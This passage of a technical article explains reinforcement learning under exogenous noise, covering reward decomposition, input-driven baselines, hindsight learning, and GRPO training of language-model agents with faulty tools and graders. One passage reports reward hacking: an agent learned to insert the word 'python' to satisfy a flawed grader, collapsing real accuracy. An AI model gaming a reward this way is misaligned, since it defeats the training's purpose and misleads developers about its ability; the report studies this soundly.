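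After the experimenters disconnected the mobile, the babies kept moving at their peak rate. Sloan and colleagues read this as an attempt to restore the lost connection. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (2026) reports the same persistence in three-month-olds in Tajikistan who had spent much of their lives bound in traditional cradles. Those infants also kicked more with the connected leg than with the free one. Persistence is weak evidence that the babies had a causal model, because conditioned behaviour usually takes a while to fade and the disconnected phase in Sloan's study lasted only about 90 seconds on average.

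Brain recordings give better evidence that infants form expectations. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, describe an EEG study of three-month-olds in which disconnecting the mobile produced a brain response that typically follows a violated expectation. According to *Infants and Mobiles*, only the babies with this response showed a marked extinction burst. A babybot that predicts nothing cannot explain this link. But expecting an outcome doesn't require a causal model. The model of Spisak and colleagues predicts what each movement will do and tries the movements whose results it predicts worst. It has no rewards or explicit measure of influence, but it reproduced the preference for the connected limb, the lack of an effect when the mobile moved at random, and sometimes an extinction burst.

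*Infants and Mobiles*, published online in May 2026 and in the July issue of *Developmental Science*, contains no new data from infants. Xu and Triesch fitted their model to kicking rates that other researchers published in 1978, by rescaling its output and searching for the best-fitting weight on surprise. A close match under these conditions shows that the model can produce the pattern, but other models can too. Xu and Triesch did not simulate a mobile that moves independently of the infant, which they name as a limitation.

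Xu and Triesch's most useful contribution to the dispute may be an experiment that nobody has yet run on babies, in which the mobile moves by itself and stops when the baby moves one particular limb. In their simulation, a learner rewarded by the mobile's movement kept that limb still and moved the others more. Xu and Triesch count this as a failure to find the cause, although it is the right policy when movement is the reward. Their own model more often moved the limb that stops the mobile. If babies did the same, it would be hard to explain their behavior as simple conditioning by movement, but the result would not show that they use CAIS, since they could also be drawn to any effect they can reliably produce.

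## A cellular network whose traffic drives the reward

A mobile phone company can adjust the settings of its base stations, the masts that connect phones to the network, so that fewer customers have low bandwidth. But a football match, breaking news or a traffic accident can change the number of customers with low bandwidth far more than any setting does, and the weather changes how much data each radio channel can carry. If an agent receives this number as a negative reward, its reward varies mostly with demand and weather.

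Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) start from this example in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. Crowds change the base station's reward independently of the agent's actions, just as the random force moved the mobile. But here the network records how many users are active, so the agent can estimate how much of the reward came from the crowd and subtract it.

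### Splitting the reward and the value

Let x be the exogenous part of the state, such as demand, and e the endogenous part, such as the load on each frequency band. The next x depends only on the current x, while the next e can depend on everything. The method writes the reward as a sum:

R = R_exo(x) + R_end(x, e, a)

Suppose that 30% of users get poor service on a match evening and 10% on an ordinary one, and that a better setting lowers either figure by 2 points. The exogenous reward is then −30 on the match evening and −10 on the ordinary one, and the endogenous reward is 2 with the better setting and 0 with the worse one. An agent that sees only the total may compare −28 for the better setting on a match evening with −10 for the worse setting on an ordinary one, which makes the worse setting look better. If the exogenous part is removed, the agent compares 2 with 0 and ranks the settings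 correctly.

To show that this subtraction is safe over many steps, Dietterich and colleagues use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. With h steps left, and R standing for mean rewards, the equation splits in two:

V(x, e; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(x, e; h)

V_exo(x; h) = R_exo(x) + γ E[V_exo(x′; h−1)]

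V_end(x, e; h) = max over a of { R_end(x, e, a) + γ E[V_end(x′, e′; h−1)] }

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, R_exo(x) is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum. With more steps left, the expected future exogenous value depends only on x, so it can move outside too. The choice of action appears only in the last equation, so any policy that is optimal for the endogenous reward is also optimal for the full reward.

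In a later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*, Trimponias and Dietterich (2023) call the additive form their main limitation, because they don't know how often real rewards have an exogenous component. Formally, any reward can be written this way. R_end may also depend on x, so we can pick any function of x as R_exo and put the remainder in R_end. A bad choice doesn't change which policy is best, since the expected total of R_exo is the same under every policy. It only removes less noise from the reward, or adds some. How much the decomposition helps in practice therefore depends on how much of the reward's variance the exogenous variables can predict.

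### The policy may still need to see the traffic

V_end still contains x. If one setting works best on quiet evenings and another on match evenings, an agent that cannot see the number of users has to compromise. Demand can safely be removed from the reward here, but the agent still needs to observe it. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) warn in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* that filtering out demand gives very poor policies for managing resources.

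In other problems the agent can ignore the exogenous variables. Trimponias and Dietterich built a small road network in which fog, snow, traffic and pedestrians add the same delay whichever road the car takes. The shortest route stays the same in all conditions, so an agent that masks these observations, as some methods for robots do, could still choose the best route.

### Finding the exogenous part in data

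Engineers often don't know which variables are exogenous, and a single sensor reading may mix the two kinds. Trimponias and Dietterich therefore search for combinations of the state variables that satisfy

I(X′; [E, A] | X) = 0

This is a conditional mutual information. It is zero when neither the endogenous state E nor the action A helps to predict the next exogenous state X′ once the current exogenous state X is known.

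Conditional mutual information is hard to estimate, so they substitute a measure they call the conditional correlation coefficient. For quantities Y and W, given Z, it starts from

Σ_YW − Σ_YZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ Σ_ZW

where each Σ is a matrix of covariances. The second term is the part of the covariance between Y and W that Z accounts for. The method rescales what is left by the spread of Y and W, then adds up the squares of all the entries. If the variables follow a joint bell curve, the result is zero exactly when Y and W are independent given Z. For other distributions it can miss a dependence that isn't linear.

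The search starts by treating the whole state as exogenous and looks for the projection with the lowest coefficient. It drops one dimension at a time until the coefficient falls below 0.05. Trimponias and Dietterich recommend a simplified version that searches with the action alone in place of [E, A], then checks the result against the full condition. Without this check, the search could accept a variable that the action influences indirectly. For example, a setting might change the load this hour, which might change the number of complaints in the next hour. The setting alone would then seem to have no effect on the complaints that immediately follow it.

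Once the search is done, a regression predicts the reward from the exogenous state. The agent subtracts the prediction from each reward and trains on the remainder.

### How much faster the agents learned

Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator of the cellular network by stitching together segments of hourly data recorded from 105 cells over five days. The agent adjusted the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band, and the reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. Agents trained on the endogenous reward converged in 165 steps. By then, agents trained on the full reward had achieved 73% of the same improvement over the manufacturer's recommended settings, and they needed another 90 steps to achieve the rest.

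Trimponias and Dietterich later tested the idea with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. They simulated linear systems with 5 to 50 state variables, about half of them designed to be exogenous, and let the agent observe only mixtures of these variables. In the 50-variable system, their methods needed 40 policy updates. Ordinary PPO had reached about half their performance after 65 updates and would have matched it after 132 if it had kept improving at the same rate. This is a rough estimate, since learning curves often flatten. In the systems with 5 and 10 variables, ordinary PPO showed no sign of learning, and changing its settings one at a time barely helped.

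The extra computation was modest. On the largest system, the slowest method took about 2,000 seconds, compared with 1,470 for ordinary PPO over the same number of steps.

The search also found more exogenous dimensions than Trimponias and Dietterich had built in, usually 49 out of 50 instead of 25. They explain that the action was a single number that pushed all the endogenous variables equally, so it could affect only one dimension of the state. This seems right for the immediate effect but too strong for later ones, because the endogenous variables also influence one another, and an equal push can become unequal a step later. Some of the 49 dimensions were probably only approximately exogenous but passed the 0.05 threshold. That did no visible harm here. In systems with several action variables, the simplified method even beat an agent that knew the intended endogenous reward, apparently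 because the additional dimensions removed more noise.

Nonlinear systems were harder. In one with 10 variables, the simplified method found fewer than 4 of the expected 9 exogenous dimensions on average. It found all 9 after Trimponias and Dietterich raised the threshold to 0.1, but they have no theory for choosing the threshold in advance.

Errors in the regression can also limit learning. In a linear system with 10 variables, 250 steps of data were enough to find nearly the same exogenous space as 7,000 steps, but the agent learned barely better than ordinary PPO. With so few examples, the regression predicted the exogenous reward badly. Performance recovered when Trimponias and Dietterich kept the early search but waited for 3,000 steps before fitting the reward.

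### When removal makes the noise worse

Removing a source of variation from a sum doesn't always make the sum less variable. The variance of the full return is

Var(exo) + Var(end) + 2 Cov(exo, end)

and only Var(end) remains after removal. Removal therefore reduces the variance only if Var(exo) + 2 Cov(exo, end) is positive. Suppose the exogenous return has variance 4, the endogenous return has variance 9, and their covariance is −5. The full return has variance 4 + 9 − 10 = 3. Removing the exogenous part raises this to 9, so estimating the value of a policy to the same precision takes three times as many trials.

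This could happen in the cellular network if good settings helped most on crowded evenings. The exogenous reward would then be low when the endogenous reward was high, and the two would partly cancel. In this example, adding a quarter of the exogenous return would reduce the variance to 2.75, which is better than subtracting all of it. Adding or subtracting any fixed multiple is as safe as full removal, because the expected exogenous return doesn't depend on the policy.

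Dietterich and colleagues tested such a case with a two-variable system. The exogenous variance was 0.235, less than the 0.388 needed to offset the negative covariance. As they predicted, an agent trained on the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward. But agents that discovered the exogenous part from data did as well as the agent trained on the full reward. Their search had found additional exogenous state, which weakened the negative correlation.

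The variance condition applies to estimating the value of one fixed policy from one starting state. Dietterich and colleagues expect similar effects in learning algorithms generally. This seems plausible, but an algorithm that already subtracts a good baseline has less noise left to remove.

### Exogenous in the data, or exogenous in fact

The search can show only that variables are statistically exogenous, meaning that the estimated transition probabilities factor in the right way. The guarantee about optimal policies needs them to be exogenous in fact. Trimponias and Dietterich define X as causally exogenous if, for every action a,

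P(X_{t+1}, …, X_H | X_t, do(A_t = a)) = P(X_{t+1}, …, X_H | X_t)

A variable can pass the statistical test even if the agent's actions can change it. The data may not include the relevant action, or two effects of an action may cancel. Trimponias and Dietterich prove that, with unlimited data, the exact test identifies a valid split if the agent gives every action some probability in every state and keeps visiting every state. To conclude that the variables are causally exogenous, they must also assume faithfulness, which rules out coincidental cancellation. PPO meets the requirement on action probabilities only at the start of training, because it tries fewer alternatives as it learns.

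The original example may have this problem too, because one of its five state variables, the number of active users, could depend partly on the settings. Poor settings might make customers give up on a call or change provider, and five days of data would not reveal customers who leave over several months. If the settings do affect the number of users, subtracting that variable's predicted contribution would remove part of the settings' effect, just as subtracting the inside temperature would for the greenhouse controller.

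### Baselines that use what happened afterwards

Sometimes the exogenous input causes problems by changing the endogenous state. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, use the example of a load balancer that sends each job to one of two equally fast servers. Jobs arrive at random, and a few are enormous. The agent sees the lengths of both queues, and its reward is minus the number of waiting jobs times the time elapsed since its last action.

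A burst of large jobs lowers the reward long after it arrives, by an amount that depends on the queues the agent has already built up. Subtracting a prediction based on current arrivals would miss most of this effect. An ordinary baseline, the average return from the current queues, doesn't help much either, because the return still depends on whether a burst or a lull follows, so a good decision can look worse than a poor one.

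Mao and colleagues let the baseline depend on the whole sequence of inputs z from the moment the agent acted, including jobs that had not yet arrived. The policy never sees this information. The training software uses it only afterwards, to compute the update.

The proof that this baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged adds one step to the proof for ordinary baselines. The future inputs don't depend on the action, and the agent draws its action using only its observation ω, so the action and the inputs are independent given ω. We can therefore hold ω and z fixed and average over actions alone. The baseline b(ω, z) is then a constant that multiplies the average score, which is zero. This holds for every ω and z, so the overall average is also zero. The added step fails if the action can influence the inputs, for instance if customers resubmit jobs that wait too long.

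In the greenhouse, a baseline built on the morning forecast removed only part of the noise from the weather. A record of the day's actual weather outdoors could remove the rest, because the vent cannot change the weather. Subtracting exogenous rewards from the return, as Dietterich and colleagues do, is a special case of the same method in which the baseline is the sum of the later exogenous rewards. Mao and colleagues also derive the baseline that gives the lowest variance, which is the same weighted average as in Han and Hu's result, but computed separately for each input sequence. This baseline can't raise the variance, because zero is always an option. In practice, Mao and colleagues use a plain average of the returns.

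Such a baseline is hard to learn because it depends on a long sequence of inputs. A recurrent neural network, which processes the inputs one by one, gave no significant improvement in early tests. Mao and colleagues instead replay the same inputs several times during training. They can then train a separate baseline for each recorded sequence, or a single one that adapts to a new sequence after a few attempts. Both options require inputs that can be repeated, as in a simulator or with recorded traces. Replaying inputs also lets several rollouts of a language-model agent share the same random events.

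On the load balancer, the new baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and gave a 33% higher reward in testing. The best policy is to pick the shorter queue, and only the agent with the new baseline came close to learning it. Mao and colleagues also tested video streaming, where the input is the changing bandwidth of the viewer's connection. Choosing a high picture quality can look like a mistake just because the connection slowed down right afterwards. The other three tasks were a simulated walker in gusts of wind, a running robot on floating tiles and an arm that follows a moving target. In all five tasks, the new baseline made training more stable and led to a better policy.

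### Replaying the record under other actions

A baseline helps the agent judge the action it took, but doesn't show what another action would have earned. Sinclair and colleagues study problems where the agent can calculate this. For example, a cloud provider must place each virtual machine requested by a customer on one of its physical machines. The provider knows exactly how a placement uses up capacity. The only unknown is which requests will come, and placements have almost no influence on that.

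An agent in this position can run any policy against a recorded sequence of requests and calculate the result, so it doesn't need to explore, and it doesn't matter who made the original decisions. The gardener's log misled the controller because heat affected both the vent and the plants. If the log had included the outdoor temperature, and the controller had known exactly how heat and the vent affect growth, it could have calculated the reward for both vent positions on each day.

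To illustrate the method, Sinclair and colleagues use a sailor who has to choose a route before knowing the wind:

| Wind | Probability | Duration, route 1 | Duration, route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

A sailor who knows how long each route takes in each wind can calculate both durations for every recorded day, while one who learns by trial and error has to sail both routes many times. Sinclair and colleagues add that comparing the routes on the same day cancels much of the noise, because a bad day usually slows both. This argument is good in general but doesn't apply to the numbers in their table, where the east wind slows route 1 and speeds up route 2. With those numbers, pairing gives no more precision than splitting the same number of voyages between the routes.

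The table shows why an agent shouldn't just copy the decision that was most often best in hindsight. Route 1 is faster on 51% of days, but only by 1, and it is slower by 99 on the rest. Sinclair and colleagues avoid this mistake by averaging each action's value instead of counting how often it is best.

Their method, hindsight learning, uses a planner that is given a complete recorded sequence and computes the best decisions for it. An action's estimated value is its immediate reward plus the best total reward the planner could achieve afterwards, averaged over many sequences. A policy then learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates, without access to the future.

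These estimates are too optimistic because the planner is given outcomes that an operator would have to guess. Suppose an operator can earn a guaranteed 6 points now, or hold its capacity until tomorrow and reserve it for one of two customers. Only one customer will need the capacity, and each is equally likely to be that one. Reserving it for the right customer earns 10 points, and reserving it for the other earns nothing. The operator has to guess, so holding the capacity is worth 5 points on average. The planner is given the right customer, so it values holding at 10, and the agent learns to wait. This error occurs even without confounding, and more recorded days won't correct it.

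Optimism does no harm if it raises the estimates of all actions equally. Sinclair and colleagues call unequal optimism hindsight bias, and they argue that it is small in many resource problems. On real request data from a large cloud provider, hindsight learning was the only method that consistently beat the placement rules already in use, by 0.1% to 5%. It also did significantly better than reinforcement learning, with or without a baseline that uses hindsight. Accepting some bias to greatly reduce noise evidently helped there. It would work less well where good decisions depend on keeping options open, or on gathering information that the hindsight planner already has.

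Later theory has studied how much the exogenous structure can help an agent learn. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) bounds the regret of an algorithm called ExAQ, meaning the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret over K episodes of H steps grows no faster than √(H⁵SK), where S is the number of exogenous states. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) examines whether an agent in such a setting needs to explore at all. If it knows how the system responds to its actions, it probably doesn't, because it sees the same demand whatever it does.

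All of this depends on recording the input itself. A shop's sales log can understate demand, because the shop can't sell more than it has in stock. On days when stock ran out, the shop's earlier orders limited its sales, and replaying the log under a larger order would wrongly suggest that nobody wanted the extra goods.

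## Language-model agents trained with faulty tools and graders

A language-model agent carries out a request by calling software tools, for example to look up an order and then issue a refund. In training, it attempts many such requests, and after each attempt a program called the grader checks the result and returns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Tools time out and graders score some results incorrectly, so the reward depends partly on luck, as it did for the load balancer.

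Developers often train these agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of G complete attempts, or rollouts. The algorithm gives rollout i an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Group Relative Policy Optimization then moves the policy's parameters by the advantage times the score of the rollout. Many versions first divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the method from REINFORCE, with the group mean as the baseline. The group mean replaces a second neural network that older methods train to predict the return.

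A baseline should be independent of the action, but the group mean is not quite independent because it includes the rollout's own reward. This does little harm, since it only multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction.

### What the group mean removes and what it leaves

Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed on an easy prompt and one of eight on a hard one. Without a baseline, every success earns a credit of 1. Subtracting the group mean reduces this to 0.125 on the easy prompt and 0.875 on the hard one. These adjusted rewards, called advantages, sum to zero within each group, so an easy prompt no longer makes everything the agent did look good. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy.

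The group mean can't remove luck that differs between rollouts of the same prompt. Two rollouts may handle a refund equally well until the refund tool goes down in one of them. That rollout fails, and the algorithm makes everything the agent wrote in it less likely, including the sensible steps. The outage doesn't depend on what the policy chose to write, so it is noise that averages out over enough groups. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that GRPO gives every decision in a rollout the same credit.

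### Giving every rollout the same luck

In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) tests a simple remedy in which all rollouts in a group face the same faults. Simulation experts have used this technique, called common random numbers, since the 1950s. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that sharing random numbers can change the variance of a comparison but not the quantity it estimates, provided that each branch on its own has the right distribution.

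Replaying the same sequence of jobs was enough for the load balancer, but tool-using agents are harder to synchronise because they make different calls in different orders. If faults were assigned by call number, one additional lookup would shift every later fault. Sakib instead ties each fault to an event, defined by the tool, the record it concerns and how often the rollout has already made that call. The first attempt to refund a given order then gets the same fault, or none, in all eight rollouts, regardless of when it happens. Free text is not part of the definition, so an agent can't trigger a new random draw by rewording its request. The rollouts can still end differently, because one agent may retry after an error and another may give up.

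The experiments take place in a simulated back office with 13 tools for managing customers, orders, stock and support tickets. The grader compares the final state of the records with the correct state, field by field. In the first condition, each eligible tool call has a 25% chance of a fault. Some faults disappear on a retry, while others are lasting outages, rate limits, outdated readings or truncated lists. About three quarters of attempts include at least one fault. In the second condition, the tools work, but the grader marks 10% of successful attempts as failures.

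### How much of the reward is luck

For a fixed prompt, Sakib splits the variance of the reward into two parts:

Var(R) = σ²_env + σ²_pol

The variance of the reward, Var(R), has two parts. One part, σ²_env, is the variance across fault schedules of the average reward under each schedule, and the other is the variance that remains when the schedule is fixed. The luck share is λ = σ²_env / Var(R). The remaining share reflects skill, but also the agent's own random choices and how well they happen to suit a particular fault.

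Suppose half of all schedules are mild, and the agent succeeds on 80% of attempts under mild schedules and 20% under the rest. It succeeds half the time overall, so the reward has variance 0.25. The two averages, 0.8 and 0.2, have variance 0.09, so the schedule accounts for 36% of the reward variance, which is the luck share. When two rollouts have separate schedules, the difference between their rewards has variance 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. When they share a schedule, its contribution cancels and the variance falls to 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. Separate schedules would therefore need about 1.6 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

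These numbers are close to those Sakib measured under tool faults, where the luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 at the start of training and 0.44 to 0.53 by the end. Luck therefore accounted for more of the remaining variation as the agents improved.

### When sharing makes the update noisier

A cleaner comparison of rewards does not guarantee a less noisy update, because the update multiplies each advantage by a score. For the faulty grader, Sakib derives exactly when sharing helps. Let r_i be the true result, S_i the score of rollout i and S̄ the average score in the group. With a perfect grader, rollout i would contribute

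c_i = r_i (S_i − S̄)

to the group's update, apart from the factor 1/G. Only successful rollouts contribute, since r_i is 0 for the others. Now let the grader reject a success with probability q. If the group shares its luck, the grader either accepts all the successes or rejects them all, and the update is complete or zero. If each rollout has its own luck, contributions drop out one at a time. The variance under sharing minus the variance without it, added up over all parameters, is

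q(1 − q)/G² × ( E‖Σ c_i‖² − E Σ ‖c_i‖² )

Sharing therefore lowers the variance when the squared length of the sum is smaller, on average, than the sum of the squared lengths. This happens when the contributions on balance oppose one another. If they are perpendicular, sharing makes no difference. If they all point the same way, sharing makes the update noisier, because losing them all together changes the update more than losing them separately.

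Sakib's counterexample has the same form as the greenhouse vent. An agent chooses between two actions by coin flip, and one action gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. The grader misses 10% of successes, and each group has eight trials. Sharing cuts the variance of the reward difference by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450. But every success pushes the single parameter towards the same action, so the variance of the gradient rises 2.2-fold, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

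Language models have many more parameters, and two successful rollouts may use quite different words. If their scores were perpendicular and equal in length, subtracting the average score would leave the contributions slightly opposed to each other. Sharing would then lower the variance for every group with at least two successes and leave it unchanged for the others. In Sakib's measurements on trained agents, the first term in the brackets was only about a fifth to a quarter of the second, so the condition held by a wide margin.

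### Eight correct answers and one unlucky one

The faulty grader does the most obvious damage when all eight rollouts are correct. There is nothing to learn from such a group, and a perfect grader would leave the policy alone. A grader that independently rejects each success with probability 10% creates a false difference with probability

1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.57

Even a 2% error rate affects 15% of these groups. In training, 2,080 of the 3,726 all-correct groups with separate luck (56%) showed a false difference, compared with none of the 3,989 groups with shared luck.

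Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the false difference. If the grader wrongly rejects one of the eight rollouts, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √0.125, or about 0.354. The rejected rollout gets an advantage of −0.875/0.354 = −2.47, and the other seven get +0.35 each, so training strongly discourages a correct answer. In a group of G rollouts, a lone rejected rollout has an advantage of −(G − 1)/√G, which is −3.75 for a group of sixteen.

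These updates cancel out over many groups because the grader is equally likely to reject any of the correct answers. They add noise to training but don't train the agent to prefer wrong answers.

### Less noise, but no clear gain in learning

Sakib trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters, for 100 steps, using 24 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Each condition had three pairs of runs, with shared luck in one run of each pair and separate luck in the other.

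| Condition and measure | Shared luck | Separate luck |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults: final success with faults | 66.8% | 61.8% |
| Tool faults: average success during training | 0.629 | 0.592 |
| Grader errors: final true success | 89.4% | 88.0% |
| Grader errors: average success during training | 0.864 | 0.862 |

Before most of the runs, Sakib registered a criterion. Average success during training had to be at least 0.03 higher with shared luck, and higher in all three pairs. Neither the tool-fault condition nor the grader-error condition met it. Under tool faults, the average difference was large enough, but in one pair the difference was −0.002. Under grader errors, the difference was only 0.003.

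The five-point difference in final success under tool faults is encouraging but uncertain, because the three pairs differed by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. When Sakib repeated one of the grader runs on a different type of accelerator, its average success during training rose from 0.852 to 0.902, a larger change than sharing produced in either condition.

The reduction in gradient noise was clearer. Sakib froze agents at eight points in two training runs and compared the two designs on the same rollouts. Sharing lowered the variance of the mean-centred gradient by 40% to 63% under tool faults and by 21% to 30% under grader errors. However, six of the eight points, counting the shared starting point, came from the run with no learning advantage, so less noise evidently doesn't guarantee faster learning.

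One possible reason is that the actual training also divides by the standard deviation and reweights the rollouts. For an estimate closer to that update, the effect under tool faults ranged from a 63% reduction to a 4% increase. Sharing also produced more groups with identical rewards under tool faults, 52% to 54% compared with about 13% for separate schedules. If an outage makes all eight rollouts fail, the agent learns nothing from that prompt.

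Training with faults seems useful in itself. Agents trained with perfect tools succeeded on 56.4% of requests when faults appeared, about five points less than agents trained with separate faults. Sharing faults could have made agents less adaptable, since they see fewer different fault schedules, but Sakib found no sign of this on two kinds of fault absent from training.

### Graders that make other mistakes

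Sakib's grader only rejects correct answers, but real graders can also accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a simple rule for errors that depend only on whether an answer is correct. If the grader accepts wrong answers at rate ρ₊ and rejects correct ones at rate ρ₋, correct answers earn 1 − ρ₋ on average and wrong ones earn ρ₊. The difference is

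J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Subtracting the group mean removes the points that any answer can get by mistake, and the learning signal is multiplied by J. Sakib's grader has J = 0.9. When J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and when J is negative, the reward favors wrong answers.

Some models tolerate a lot of such noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward was wrong for 40% of the training questions (J = 0.2). Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were wrong, although slower learning would be expected at J = 0.4. Which rewards are wrong also matters. In another experiment, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered accuracy by less than two points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered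 it by three to five. This fits Sakib's concern about differences within a group.

In practice, grading errors tend to affect many answers to the same prompt at once. Programs that compare an answer with a reference often reject correct answers in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In one audit, such failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts of the same prompt, although Gupta and Joshi note that shared difficulty may explain part of this. For graders of this kind, treating errors as independent, as Sakib does, probably overstates how often a correct answer is scored lower than another correct answer.

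Errors that an agent can trigger are much more dangerous. When a grader accepted any response containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Responses with that word did receive higher rewards, so the agent correctly learned what the grader rewarded. Averaging over more rollouts would only have strengthened this behavior, as with the noisy television. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the agent did not exploit it.

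If the error rates are known, the trainer can correct for them. One method sends about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second grader and uses the results to estimate how often the first grader is wrong. The method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers added errors that depended on format, but by only one to three points with real graders. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such corrections against errors that the agent can trigger.

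### Models that improved on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve when trained on coin-flip rewards, even though these have J = 0 and so should teach it nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500. Training with correct rewards raised this by 29.1 percentage points, training with random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

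GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalises unrewarded answers. When rewards are random, these answers are just as likely to be correct as the rewarded ones, so the share of rewarded answers that were correct does not explain why random rewards worked.

Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's existing behavior. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose above 90%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the Llama models.

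They suggest that clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, favors such habits. Clipping is meant to stop the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) from changing too much in one round. With a typical setting, the algorithm stops rewarding an increase beyond 1.2 times the old probability. A token at 2% can rise to only 2.4%, but one at 80% can rise to 96%. With clipping, the updates no longer average to zero, and they strengthen what the model already tends to write. This push comes from the training software, like the drift that Marek and Ryabinin found. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared and the results varied randomly. In their 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, they present clipping as the explanation and conclude that the gains do not reflect real improvements in ability.

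Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a newer set. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the model did far better without the official chat template even before reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B, which improved when trained with incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo did not.

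In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model also improved with random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. A smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test did not improve in the same way. They conclude that strong models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their credit. But their formula implies that the expected credit for correct answers is zero regardless of the model's strength. Their account can therefore explain why strong models are harmed less, but not why they improve.

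The newest experiments show that memorisation does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2 saved at successive points in its original training and trained them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early versions gained almost nothing from random rewards. A version from the start of the final stage, when the developers added more specialised data, gained an average of 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. This gain came from four of its eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than ten.

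Mao, Yu and colleagues tested whether the sampled answers explained the difference by training two versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. They also replaced the questions with random tokens. One version still reached up to 68.5% accuracy if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed near its starting accuracy of 20.5% without that instruction. They suggest that random updates can help a model use abilities it already has.

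Part of such a gain could come from chance alone. Random updates that average to zero can still raise average accuracy when accuracy starts low, because it cannot fall below zero. If random training moves the log-odds of a correct answer up or down by 2 with equal probability, a model that starts at 13.5% ends at about 54% or 2%, for an average of 28%. This explanation would fit the OLMo results, where a few large successes raised the average. It does not fit the result for Chen and colleagues' Llama model, which started at 65.6%, because the same random changes would lower its average accuracy to 57%.

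No single explanation covers all these results, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The reward could not have taught the models which answers were correct, so the gains must have come from what the models already knew, the prompts or the training algorithm. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. When a new training method is tested only on such a model, much of its apparent success may come from effects that random rewards would also produce. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing several model families and including a run with random rewards for comparison.

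## Lucky outcomes mistaken for good decisions

Developers can train an agent without credit assignment by having a model imitate successful attempts at a task. Some train the model only on those attempts. Others train it on every attempt to predict the agent's next action from the situation and the return that followed. To use such a model, they enter a high return and carry out the action it predicts. Decision Transformer, which does this with the architecture behind language models, is a well-known example.

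Training a model to imitate successful attempts works when outcomes depend only on actions. When outcomes also depend on chance, some attempts succeed through luck, and the model learns to imitate those too.

### Asking for a high return

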